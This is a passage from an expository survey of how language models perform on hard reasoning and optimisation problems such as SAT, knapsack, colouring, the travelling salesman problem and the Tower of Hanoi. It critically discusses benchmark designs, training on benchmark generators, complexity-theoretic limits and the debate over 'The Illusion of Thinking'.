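The factor of 51 overstates the contrast between the formulas given to the models. Verma tested them on formulas with 12 to 30 variables, because their accuracy falls towards its minimum on larger ones. At 24 variables, the median number of conflicts was 113 for expanders and 33 for ladders, a ratio of about 3.4. Other influences on the answer could easily mask a threefold difference in search.

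Yes/no grading is a further weakness because all the ladder and expander formulas are unsatisfiable, so accuracy on them is just how often a model answers "unsatisfiable". Llama 4 never gave that answer for the random formulas, satisfiable or not, so its scores on the ladder and expander formulas may reflect which layouts change its usual answer.

The models also wrote too little to search much. Llama 3.3's median reply on these formulas, which have dozens of clauses, was about 555 tokens. Verma excluded two reasoning models because they gave no readable verdict on more than 70% of the formulas. The accuracy results are therefore good evidence that a solver's workload doesn't predict the mistakes of models that hardly search. The question is still open for the strongest reasoning models, which write out long searches.

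Jiang and Cai (2026), in *Beyond Clause Count*, argue that models' failures on unsatisfiable formulas are best understood in terms of the length of the shortest proof. They found large differences in difficulty between kinds of Tseitin formula with the same number of clauses, but Verma points out that the number of variables, prompt length and clause length also varied between their groups. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that Tseitin formulas are hard for both solvers and language models because the contradiction appears only when all the demands are taken together. This is compatible with Verma's results, in which all three models did badly on both kinds of network. The disagreement is over whether formulas that are harder for solvers are also harder for models.

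Even for a solver, how hard an instance is depends on the method. Gaussian elimination quickly solves instances built on expanders and on ladders, and it also solves those with the odd-and-even planting described earlier. A model that spotted the pattern and added up the demands would do well on both expanders and ladders, and its success would be better evidence of reasoning than a long search.

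### What "controlled difficulty" means for a language model

Changing the density of a random formula also changes the length of the prompt, the number of solutions, the likely verdict and the solver's workload, so any of these could explain a drop in a model's accuracy. Models can also do badly on formulas that are easy for solvers, such as the largest 3-SAT formulas of Yang and colleagues, which need almost no search.

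Testing the effect of search effort requires holding a formula's other properties fixed. This is practical with 20 variables and 85 clauses, because a computer can count each formula's solutions exactly. A designer could select satisfiable formulas with, say, exactly four solutions, split them by the number of conflicts they cause a solver, and ask models for a satisfying assignment. A lower score on the high-conflict group would be evidence that formulas requiring more search are harder for models. Selecting formulas with equal numbers of conflicts but either one solution or fifty would test the effect of the number of solutions in the same way. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to 2-SAT, using formulas whose structure and wording can be varied separately.

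Each formula would also need several copies with renamed variables and shuffled clauses. Llama 3.3's drop of 93 points is far larger than any gap between ladders and expanders, so testing only one version of each formula could hide the effect under study. The result would hold only for the models tested, and a model that writes 500 tokens may fail for different reasons from one that writes 20,000.

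## Do models solve the problem or recognise a familiar one?

Fresh instances protect a test against memorised answers, but much less against memorised methods. A model that has learned to rank knapsack items by value per unit of weight can apply that rule to a list of items nobody has seen.

People mostly use reasoning tests to predict how a model will handle problems it has not met. A model that has learned a standard method for knapsack problems is skilled at them, but that skill is weak evidence of how it will handle new problems. A tester can measure how much the model depends on the familiar form by presenting the same instance differently, as Verma did by renaming the variables in logic formulas.

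### One instance, eight wordings

Duchnowski and colleagues did this for optimisation problems. Their dataset, EHOP (Everyday Hard Optimization Problems), presents each knapsack, travelling salesman and colouring instance in eight wordings: a textbook version, three everyday stories, and inverted forms of all four.

In one of the knapsack stories, a stand has a fixed amount of lemonade to sell. There, the three-item bag from earlier would become a stand with 10 litres, one customer offering 30 for 6 litres, and two others offering 24 and 23 for 5 litres each. The best choice is still to serve the two smaller orders, for a total of 47.

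In the inverted version, the task is to find the selection with the least total value that weighs at least some minimum. The minimum is the total weight of the items minus the original capacity, which here is 16 − 10 = 6. B and C weigh 5 each, so neither is enough alone. A weighs 6 and is worth 30, and every other selection that is heavy enough is worth more. The answer is therefore A, the item that the original solution leaves out. The same holds for any instance, because maximising the value of the packed items minimises the value of those left out.

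In the inverted travelling salesman problem, every distance is subtracted from the same constant and the goal is to find the longest tour. All tours of an instance use the same number of distances, so the best tour stays the same. In the inverted colouring problem, two *unconnected* points can't share a colour, and the generator swaps connected and unconnected pairs to match.

The table gives the percentage of optimal answers on 150 random instances of each problem. GPT-4o received the "Let's think step by step" prompt.

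| Problem | Wording | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Textbook | 60.7 | 100.0 |
| | Stories (average) | 54.2 | 97.1 |
| | Inverted textbook | 1.3 | 38.0 |
| Knapsack | Textbook | 48.0 | 62.7 |
| | Stories (average) | 46.2 | 62.4 |
| | Inverted textbook | 50.7 | 67.3 |
| Travelling salesman | Textbook | 31.3 | 34.7 |
| | Stories (average) | 29.6 | 22.7 |
| | Inverted textbook | 17.3 | 28.0 |

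Duchnowski and colleagues conclude that standard models often recite when they appear to reason. The stories are weak evidence for this, because they lowered GPT-4o's scores by only a few points and their effect on other models varied. On colouring, Llama 3.1 70B fell from 38.7% to 20.9%, while Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, rose from 34.7% to 51.1%.

Inversion had a much larger effect, especially on colouring, where GPT-4o solved 91 of the textbook instances and two of the inverted ones. The two versions are equally hard for a solver, but the inverted one is probably harder for a reader. In the four-point example from earlier, the connected pairs are 1–3, 1–4 and 2–4, and the points in each pair need different colours. The inverted prompt would list 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4 instead, and the model would first have to work out which pairs are missing from the list. This extra step may explain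 some of GPT-4o's drop.

The inverted travelling salesman problem is a cleaner test because the prompt still lists every distance and the simple rule carries over exactly. Always moving to the farthest city gives the same tour that the nearest-city rule gives on the original problem. Even so, GPT-4o fell from 31.3% to 17.3%, a drop too large to attribute to chance. R1's drop of 6.7 points could be chance.

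One possible explanation is that models overlook the reversed rule and solve the textbook problem instead. Duchnowski and colleagues found that about 10% of GPT-4o's wrong answers to inverted questions would have been optimal for the textbook question with the same numbers. This undercounts misreadings, because a model that misreads the rule can also get the textbook problem wrong. GPT-4o solved about half of the textbook questions with the same style of prompt, so perhaps a fifth of its failures were misreadings. Telling the models which standard problem a question resembled usually didn't close the gap.

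The reasoning models' scores varied widely across the wordings but showed no consistent drop. Duchnowski and colleagues read 100 of R1's non-optimal attempts and found that in 93 it had reached its token limit before settling on an answer. R1 also named the underlying textbook problem about 70% of the time. It did so almost as often on inverted textbook questions, where it often added that the question was not the standard problem. R1 could therefore recognise a familiar problem without blindly applying the standard version, and the inverted colouring scores may mostly reflect unfinished work.

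### What the simple rule's 98% implies

The simple colouring rule from earlier was optimal on 98% of these random networks, so almost none of them requires any search. A model could therefore get a perfect score on the textbook version, as R1 did, by learning one short procedure and applying it carefully. GPT-4o scored 60.7%, so it often failed to do even that.

Duchnowski and colleagues therefore built a harder set from instances on which the simple rules fail. GPT-4o's score fell to 25.0% on textbook colouring and 18.0% on the textbook knapsack. They take this as further evidence that the models mostly work greedily. The colouring comparison is slightly unfair because the harder set leaves out networks of four or five points, on which the rule almost never fails.

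In the harder set, GPT-4o scored 36.7% on the inverted knapsack questions, twice its score on the textbook ones. This fits the greedy explanation, because the filter removed only instances that the best-ratio rule solves in the textbook version, and a greedy approach to the inverted question can select different items. On the three-item instance, the best-ratio rule fails, but looking for a single item that is heavy enough gives A, the right answer to the inverted question.

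R1 still coloured 98% of the harder networks optimally, so it was not just applying the rule that fails on them. But it may have needed little more than that rule, because colouring the points in random order gives an optimal answer on 45% of these networks. Trying several orders and keeping the best would solve many of the rest.

### Finding a graph inside a formula

Newer models can recognise a familiar problem even without its usual wording. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Konstantine Arkoudas and Serafim Batzoglou, May 2026) presents ProofGrid, a suite of tests. In one test, the model must prove a conclusion from a set of logical formulas, in steps that a program checks. Seventy of the 300 problems encode small networks that can't be coloured with three colours.

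The prompt presents a network-colouring problem as logical formulas, without mentioning networks or colours. Each point is represented by three variables, one per colour, so "A13 or A14 or A15" means that a particular point has at least one of the three colours. Other formulas forbid joined points from having the same colour.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro explicitly identified the formulas as a colouring problem in more than a dozen of the 70 problems. In one, it described each group of three variables as a point, picked out four points that were all joined to each other, and pointed out that three colours can't be enough for them. It then wrote out a proof by cases.

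Models struggled with two families of formulas that have no telling local pattern to notice. One family hides a counting argument. Its formulas require at least half of certain connections to be chosen and also allow at most half, in a way that makes it impossible to meet both conditions. No model reached 40% on this family, though Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score at 72%. The other family is the Tseitin formulas from the previous section.

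Arkoudas and Batzoglou designed the problems to contain nothing a model could remember, and they concede that recognition undermines this aim. They argue that it is still not a loophole, because a mathematician who recognised a problem in the same way would get credit for insight. Recalling a well-known proof is retrieval and reveals little about reasoning, but working out that an unfamiliar formula describes a network is reconstruction. The model has to spot regularities, guess what produced them and translate the problem back.

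The argument is persuasive for the translation step, but the step after it can be very easy. Most of ProofGrid's colouring networks have ten points or fewer, with each possible line having a 60% to 90% chance of being present. A random ten-point network with 75% of its lines contains about 37 groups of four mutually joined points on average, and any one of them proves that three colours are not enough. The score therefore shows that a model can find the network and recall one fact about it. To test what the model does after recognising the problem, a designer could use networks that need four colours but contain no such group.

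A model that recognises a familiar problem may solve it with a shortcut, which hides how well the model searches. If the test is meant to measure whether the model can solve problems of this kind, though, the shortcut is part of the ability. Instances on which the familiar method gives a wrong answer are useful for both purposes, because they distinguish a model that checks whether a method applies from one that uses it regardless.

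### Fresh instances from a known source

The strongest evidence that a learned method can work on new instances comes from programs that AI wrote. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write a satisfiability solver for each of 189 families of formulas, where the formulas in a family share an origin. The model could study 80% of each family's formulas, and the team tested the finished solver on the other 20%.

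The specialists were on average five times as fast as the best of four competition-winning solvers on each family, including the time to check their answers. They matched or beat that best solver on 64% of the families, at an average cost of 37 dollars each. A general solver assembled from more than a hundred prototype specialists won the SAT track of the 2026 SAT Competition.

Many of the specialists recover the structure that the translation into logic had hidden, then use a method suited to it instead of the usual search. One identifies formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves them unsatisfiable by counting, because they require more rooks than the rows can hold. The test formulas were new examples of a family already familiar to it.

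A benchmark generator also produces a family of instances. These results show that there is often a trick to learn, and that a modest sample of instances can be enough to find it. But they concern programs, so they don't show that a model answering in text learns such a trick.

### Training on the generators

A developer can also use a benchmark's generator and checker to train a model by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts many questions, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The main alternative is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers.

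*NPHardEval* included an early test of whether training on old versions of a benchmark would raise scores on new ones. It fine-tuned three small models, Phi-2, Mistral-7b and Qwen-14b, on one to five earlier versions, using questions paired with only the answers. Mistral-7b's weighted accuracy on sorting a list and finding a number in it rose from 0.15 to 1.00, but scores on most of the harder tasks fell to zero. The paper concluded that the benchmark was hard to game, at least by this basic method.

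The zeros don't support that conclusion. On the true-or-false colouring questions, Mistral-7b fell from 0.58 to 0.00 after training on a single version, and Qwen-14b fell from 0.56 to 0.00. Neither guessing nor a fixed reply is likely to score exactly zero. More likely, the grading program couldn't read the replies, or something else went wrong in training or grading.

The designers also tried to distinguish learning from mimicking by putting five worked examples in the prompt that were easier than the question, equally hard or harder. They reasoned that a model that had learned the method would do well however hard the examples were. GPT-4 Turbo's scores on the sorting task barely changed with the difficulty of the examples, and they counted this as learning. But it already scored 1.00 without any examples, so this result can't show that it learned from them.

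The open model Yi-34b appeared to be imitating the examples in its prompt rather than solving the problem. It scored 0.60 when the examples were as difficult as the question and 0.05 when they were slightly easier. However, 91% of its replies were unreadable with the easier examples, compared with 30% with the others. The test used only two tasks, both in P, so its results don't directly apply to NP-hard problems.

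Later teams trained models on NP-hard problems in earnest. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter model described earlier, which raised its share of feasible answers from 29.6% to 93.1% and its average ratio to a heuristic from 14.6% to 46.6%. The test instances were new and at least as large as those in training.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Forge*, report the same headline scores and largely the same team, so the two papers are best read as one experiment. The later one adds useful comparisons. (Its abstract gives GPT-4o's feasibility rate as 29.6%, which is the untrained small model's score. GPT-4o's was 62.1%.)

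*NPG-Muse* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained two small models on three problems: the travelling salesman problem, finding the largest group of mutually joined points in a network, and finding the fewest edits that turn one network into another. The models first learned to imitate 9,000 correct solutions written by QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, and were then trained further with reinforcement learning. All the training instances were small, with 4 to 9 cities or points for two of the problems and 4 to 14 for the other.

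The table shows percentage scores before and after training. MATH-500 contains 500 competition-style mathematics questions. The logic scores come from different tests, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Trained model | Trained problems | MATH-500 | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 7B | Feasible: 29.6 → 93.1 | 72.4 → 74.6 | 42.9 → 44.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, 7B | Optimal, small: 25.7 → 86.7; large: 1.6 → 28.1 | 69.6 → 70.9 | 9.2 → 10.5 |
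| Wang and colleagues, 8B | Optimal, small: 23.5 → 79.6; large: 1.2 → 22.7 | 64.5 → 85.5 | 11.9 → 26.0 |

All three models improved greatly on the problems they practised. Most of the gain on larger instances, which Wang and colleagues cite as evidence of real generalisation, comes from one problem. On these instances, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 2.4% to 69.2% at finding the largest joined group, but only from 1.2% to 9.4% on tours.

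Both 7B models gained little elsewhere. The 2.2-point gain on MATH-500 is 11 questions out of 500, which could be chance. The two teams started from the same 7B model, but the MATH-500 scores they report for it before training differ by 2.8 points, more than either team gained by training.

Li and colleagues credit the wider improvement to habits that optimisation teaches, such as checking constraints and refining an answer. Their comparison with a model trained only on mathematics weakens this explanation, because the average score across five general tests rose by 3.2 points after training on optimisation problems and by 3.5 after training on mathematics. The benefit may come from reinforcement learning on almost any questions with checkable answers. Supervised training on solutions to the same optimisation problems lowered the average by 12 points.

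The team also suggested, based on the earlier version of the experiment, that training on more kinds of problem improves transfer. But the average score on the general tests barely changed, at 53.0 after training on three kinds, 52.9 with five, 53.1 with seven and 53.6 with all ten.

The 8B model is the exception, and its gains on mathematics and logic are too large to be chance. However, it started as a base model that had mostly learned to predict text, whereas the 7B model had already learned to follow instructions. Imitating thousands of long solutions from a strong reasoning model might help a base model whatever the solutions were about.

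On the 2024 AIME contest, the 8B model's score rose from 11.5% to 30.6% after the imitation stage, then fell to 23.6% after reinforcement learning. A fair test would train a second copy on equally long solutions to other problems, but Wang and colleagues compared their models with larger ones that had not had this training.

### What a score means after training on its generator

Li and colleagues describe their benchmark as free of contamination because a program generates every instance, so none can appear in a training set. This is true of the instances, but the same generators, with different size settings, also produced the training data. The trained model's score therefore reflects training on similar problems and can't be compared directly with the score of a model that had no such training. This applies to its narrow lead over o3 in feasible answers.

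Keeping a generator private offers limited protection, because anyone can write a short program that produces knapsack questions. The leading AI companies also publish little about what they train on, so an outsider can't tell whether a high score from a commercial model reflects general ability or training on the same kind of problem.

Keeping whole kinds of problem out of training is a better safeguard than keeping out only some instances. Wang and colleagues tested their models on NP-hard network problems that were not used in training. The 8B model improved from 9.5% to 32.9%, but the 7B model fell from 15.2% to 10.7%. The 7B model scored 86.7% on the small problems it had practised, so testing only on those would have missed the decline.

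Training can also make a low score more informative, because unfamiliarity no longer explains it. When Li and colleagues ran experiments on the travelling salesman problem alone, their best version returned a valid tour every time. But its average ratio to a simple heuristic was 0.29, meaning its typical tour was more than three times as long as the heuristic's. The model had learned the rules of the problem but was still poor at finding short tours.

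## What does a fall in accuracy on larger instances show?

In almost every test so far, models do well on small instances and worse on large ones, and on some problems their accuracy drops to about zero. Several causes, alone or together, could produce this decline, so it does not by itself show that the models never had a real method.

| Possible cause | What happens on a large instance | Evidence that would point to it |
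|---|---|---|
| No general method | The model only knows answers or tricks for small cases | It fails as soon as the method is needed, however much room it has to write |
| Accumulating errors | The method is right, but one slip in a long calculation spoils the answer | Success declines steadily with the number of steps |
| Output limit | The answer does not fit in the allowed length | Replies are correct up to the point where they stop |
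| Giving up early | The model guesses or stops although it has room left | Replies get shorter as instances get harder |
| Computational limit | No procedure of reasonable length solves all such instances | Failures occur where a lot of search is needed, not on long but simple tasks |

### Limits from complexity theory

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits the sequential work it can do before producing each token. A chain of thought lets it do more, because it can read what it has already written and continue from there. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much the extra steps add for an input of length n. Some of the limits in the table depend on standard conjectures in complexity theory.

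| Length of the chain of thought | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Not even whether a network of one-way links has a route between two given points |
| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can compute |
| About n² | Whether a network of one-way links has a route between two given points |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

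To prove the last row, Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine. It has nowhere to store the tape, so it reconstructs the part it needs. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) that it adds up the machine's past movements to find the machine's current position, looks for the last time the machine was there, and reads off the symbol written then. In the other direction, each token takes only polynomial computation, so polynomially many tokens can't solve any problem outside P. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly shows that a chain of T steps is enough to simulate a circuit with T gates.

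If P and NP differ, no transformer with a chain of thought of polynomial length can answer every instance of an NP-complete problem correctly. It must fail on infinitely many instances, because a program could correct any finite number of failures by storing the right answers. The same limit applies to any other program that runs in polynomial time, so it isn't specific to language models. It also doesn't determine how common the failures are or at what instance size they begin.

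The theorem therefore cannot explain why a model fails on ten cities. The Bellman–Held–Karp method from earlier finds the shortest tour of ten cities with about 9,200 additions. A limit of n⁵ steps is polynomial, and for ten cities it allows 100,000 steps, more than enough if each addition counts as one step. The same limit is just high enough for 15 cities and too low for 16. For 60 cities it allows 780 million steps, while the method needs about 5 × 10²⁰.

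Like the 3-SAT proof by Pan and colleagues, the theorem doesn't show what training will produce. The construction assumes an idealised form of attention (the mechanism by which a transformer uses earlier tokens) and numbers whose precision grows with the length of the text. Kolaitis and Sengupta call it a central challenge to relate such results to trained models. Real models also have a fixed maximum output length, which can prevent them from finishing a long but simple task well before complexity theory becomes relevant.

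### How small errors become a sudden fall

The Tower of Hanoi is a good example of a long but simple task. The task is to move a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Finding it requires no search. Every other move is of the smallest disk, always in the same direction around the pegs, and each move in between is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

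Suppose a model follows this rule and gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. It completes a solution of L moves with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = p^L$$

With ten disks and 99.9% accuracy per move, this is 0.999 to the power 1,023, or about 36%.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accurate per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
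| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | About 0 | 1.7% | 66% |

If a model makes each move in the Tower of Hanoi correctly 99.9% of the time, its chance of solving the puzzle drops from 77% with eight disks to under 2% with twelve. The model is just as accurate on each move, even though the drop looks like a breakdown on a graph. The number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk, so the chance of avoiding every mistake shrinks.

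The formula also limits how suddenly the success rate can fall. Whatever the accuracy per move, a drop from 90% to 10% takes about 22 times as many moves, which for this puzzle means between four and five more disks. A much steeper fall would need another explanation. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the size of the instance, the same drop takes an instance about 22 times as large, so the decline would look gradual.

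Reasoning models check their work and correct some mistakes, so p is best understood as the accuracy after correction. p may also change with the size of the puzzle.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 a team at Apple published the best-known study of such declines. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could adjust:

- **Tower of Hanoi**, as described above.
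- **Checker Jumping**, in which red and blue checkers in a row must swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour. With n checkers of each colour, it takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing**, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World**, in which stacks of blocks must be rearranged into a given order.

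A simulator checked every move. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and between DeepSeek-R1 and the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3.

Shojaee and colleagues found that ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did clearly better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on the largest.

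The reasoning models used more tokens as the puzzles grew, then fewer near the point where accuracy collapsed, although they were usually well below the length limit. This pattern was strongest in o3-mini. Yang and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall on NP-complete problems. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' problem-solving ability does not generalise beyond a certain complexity.

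They also put a solution algorithm into the prompt for two of the puzzles, and the models still failed at about the same sizes. For the Tower of Hanoi, this suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the method rather than finding it. The Checker Jumping result is harder to interpret, because the supplied algorithm was a backtracking search that tries every possible move. A model that followed it would still have had to search.

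### The objections and the reply

Within days, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the collapse came mostly from the design of the experiment. (Lawsen credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) The clearest error was in River Crossing. With the three-person boat used in the larger puzzles, no solution exists for six or more pairs, yet models that failed to solve these puzzles received zero.

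Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles from a revised version. They said this was because it becomes a different kind of puzzle at six pairs, where a boat for four works best. They did not say that the original instances had no solution. They pointed out that most of the models already failed on the three-pair puzzle, which takes only 11 crossings.

Lawsen also objected that long answers exceed the models' token limits. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the full list of moves for 12 disks but not 13. The revised paper drops the larger towers. Token limits can't explain the main result, because most models failed before nine disks, where the list would take about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that the models chose to stop early. One model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

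The position of the first mistake is evidence against that explanation. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks it came within roughly the first 100 of 1,023. A model that had only cut its list short would have made no wrong moves before it stopped.

Lawsen then asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. They were nearly always right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, although the number of trials was small. This shows that the models know the method, but a model that knows a method can still make mistakes when applying it hundreds of times.

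Lawsen's most general criticism was that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Each Hanoi move takes a small, fixed amount of thought, whereas finding the shortest solution in Blocks World is NP-hard. Shojaee and colleagues' results support this. The models solved more than half of the Hanoi puzzles that need about 100 moves, but consistently failed River Crossing puzzles that need about ten. If the models had been equally accurate per move on both puzzles, a 50% success rate over 100 moves would imply about 93% over ten.

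Choosing a move in River Crossing must therefore have been harder for these models. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of the puzzle in training.

### Do the collapses fit the error arithmetic?

Shojaee and colleagues tested whether randomness could explain the collapse, since a model normally picks each token partly by chance. DeepSeek-R1 failed at eight disks with the randomness switched off. With the usual randomness, it solved eight disks 18.2% of the time and failed at nine. They concluded that randomness was not the main cause.

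These figures are still quite consistent with accumulating errors. A success rate of 18.2% over 255 moves implies an accuracy of about 99.3% per move, which predicts 3% success with nine disks. A model with a 3% chance of success would fail all 25 attempts more than 40% of the time. The test without randomness adds little. There is only one Hanoi puzzle for each number of disks, and a model that always picks the likeliest token gives essentially the same reply every time, so its score at each size must be about 0% or 100%.

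Another of their findings fits less well with constant accuracy per move, which would put the first mistake after about the same number of moves on average, however many disks there were. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but with ten it made more than 100 moves without one. Larger towers may make each move harder to get right, perhaps because the model has more disks to keep track of.

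Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, so the length of a single reply was not the cause. Errors could still accumulate over the 255 moves that eight disks require.

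Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and began to struggle at four disks. In most trials they made only legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal, which looks more like losing track of the plan than making a single mistake.

On River Crossing, the team used only solvable puzzles, and Gemini solved some with 100 pairs and a boat for four. These are long but easy, because two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the cycle repeats. This routine takes 197 crossings and never separates an actor from their agent, so it breaks no rule. The hardest puzzle was five pairs with a boat for three, the most pairs for which a boat of that size is enough. It has few valid solutions and no such simple routine.

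### Long chains without hard search

Accuracy also falls on problems that are easy for a computer at any size. The main task in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is to find a route through a network of one-way links, which takes time proportional to the size of the network. The paper's dataset, DeepRD, has 2,220 examples, some written as chains of "if someone is X, they are Y" statements.

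They measure difficulty by *lookahead*, the number of steps a solver must explore to find the correct first step. Suppose links run from 5 to 4, 5 to 3, 4 to 1 and 3 to 6, and the task is to get from 5 to 6. Point 5 has two exits, and a solver must look two steps ahead to find that 3 is the right choice, so the lookahead is 2.

Even the hard category of NLGraph, an older benchmark, has an average lookahead below about 1.8. DeepSeek-R1 scored 96% on that category and o3-mini 99%. When Rameshkumar and colleagues raised the lookahead as far as 800, the accuracy of reasoning models dropped abruptly. NP-hardness can't explain the drop, because the problem is in P.

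The models also failed on long chains with no branches, where the only task is to follow each link to the next. The chains had up to 1,536 steps, and a model with 99.9% accuracy per step would complete the longest about 22% of the time. Rameshkumar and colleagues concluded that the models don't generalise beyond the complexity of typical training examples, but the failures on chains suggest that the models may simply make mistakes often in long copying tasks.

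*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026), which tested five models on reasoning chains of increasing depth, gives some support to this. The average step at which a model's written working first went wrong predicted its accuracy better than the model's size did. The working had gone wrong in 14.5% of the correct answers, so checking only final answers makes long reasoning look more reliable than it is.

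### Does an abrupt fall prove pattern matching?

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, ran a similar study in April 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They used nine puzzles, each with at least five difficulty levels, and a program checked every answer. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. Results on six of the nine show how uneven the six models were:

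| Puzzle | Result |
|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability | Most models failed from level 3, but GPT-5 Pro passed all six levels |
| Tower of Hanoi | Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed level 4 |
| Water jugs (measure an exact amount with two jugs) | All passed level 3, only Gemini 3 Pro passed level 4, and none passed level 5 |
| River Crossing | Only GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro remained reliable at higher levels |
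| Rubik's Cube | Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 6 |
| Sudoku | Nearly all failed at every level; GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 solved only level 1 |

GPT-5 Pro passed every level of an NP-complete problem but failed level 4 of the Tower of Hanoi, which needs no search. Complexity class is a poor guide to these results. The levels also aren't comparable across puzzles, although they were meant to be.

Utsho and colleagues tested the hypothesis that, as puzzles get harder, accuracy should decline gradually if models reason algorithmically and collapse abruptly if they match patterns. They found that accuracy fell rapidly, most steeply between levels 3 and 4, and concluded that the models rely on brittle heuristics.

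The error arithmetic contradicts the hypothesis, because a model that applies the correct Hanoi algorithm but makes an occasional error would also show an abrupt fall in accuracy. Utsho and colleagues give the same formula for the Tower of Hanoi and note that it leads to a sharp collapse.

The design also makes falls look abrupt. Utsho and colleagues record each result as a pass, a fail or a "collapse" (no complete, readable answer), so a model can pass a puzzle at one level and fail it at the next even if its chance of success declines slowly. They define level 5 as beyond the typical capacity of reasoning models, so widespread failure there is partly a result of how they set the scale.

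Some declines, however, are too steep for compounding errors to explain. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of equalities between up to 144 variables and asked whether two of the variables must be equal. If the list contains a = b and b = c, then a and c are equal at depth 2, because two links connect them.

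With its reasoning mode off, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave wrong answers about 4.4% of the time at depth 1, 58% at depth 2 and 85% at depth 3. At 95.6% accuracy per link, the formula predicts error rates of about 9% at depth 2 and 13% at depth 3. All of these pairs are equal, so these error rates mean the model usually answered "no" unless the list stated the equality directly. This is what one would expect of a model that isn't combining the links at all.

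DeepSeek-R1 made far fewer errors, but its error rate also grew faster than the formula predicts, from about 0.04% at depth 3 to 0.78% at depth 7. A constant risk per link would have raised the rate to only about 0.09%, though Zheng and colleagues describe the growth as multiplicative error accumulation. Longer connections may also require more searching, since each step can lead to several other variables, most of them irrelevant.

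With its reasoning mode on, DeepSeek-V3.2 had an error rate of about 1% on 144 variables, even at the density of equalities where it did worst. With the mode off, its worst error rate was above 90%. The model therefore had a method, and the steep fall in accuracy showed only that it did not use the method when it answered without a long chain of thought.

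## What changes when the model may write code or call a solver?

Most of the scores so far come from the *no-tools condition*, in which a model can only write text. In the *tools condition* it may run code, which can usually call a solver. The difference is large because the instances in text-only tests are tiny for a solver. Most of these tests use at most 40 cities, while the solver Concorde typically took a tenth of a second on real maps of up to 300.

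With a solver available, the model no longer has to search. It has to choose a method and state the problem correctly. For the three-item knapsack, it could write

$$\text{maximise } 30a + 24b + 23c \quad \text{subject to } 6a + 5b + 5c \le 10, \quad a, b, c \in \{0, 1\}$$

and the solver would return B and C at once. Suppose the model instead lets a, b and c take any value between 0 and 1. That is the relaxation from earlier, so the solver returns 49.2 with a valid proof, but for the wrong problem.

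The travelling salesman problem is easier to get wrong. A natural first attempt gives every pair of cities a variable $x_{ij}$, equal to 1 if the tour joins them directly, and requires every city to have exactly two connections. If six cities form two distant clusters of three, the cheapest answer is two separate triangles. To rule this out, the model must add a constraint for every group S of three or more cities that leaves at least one city out:

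$$\sum_{i<j,\; i,j \in S} x_{ij} \le |S| - 1$$

In a larger tour, the subtour elimination rule allows at most two connections among any three cities, so it excludes a triangle, which uses three. Peran and colleagues list mistakes with this rule among the errors that models make repeatedly.

### The same instances with and without tools

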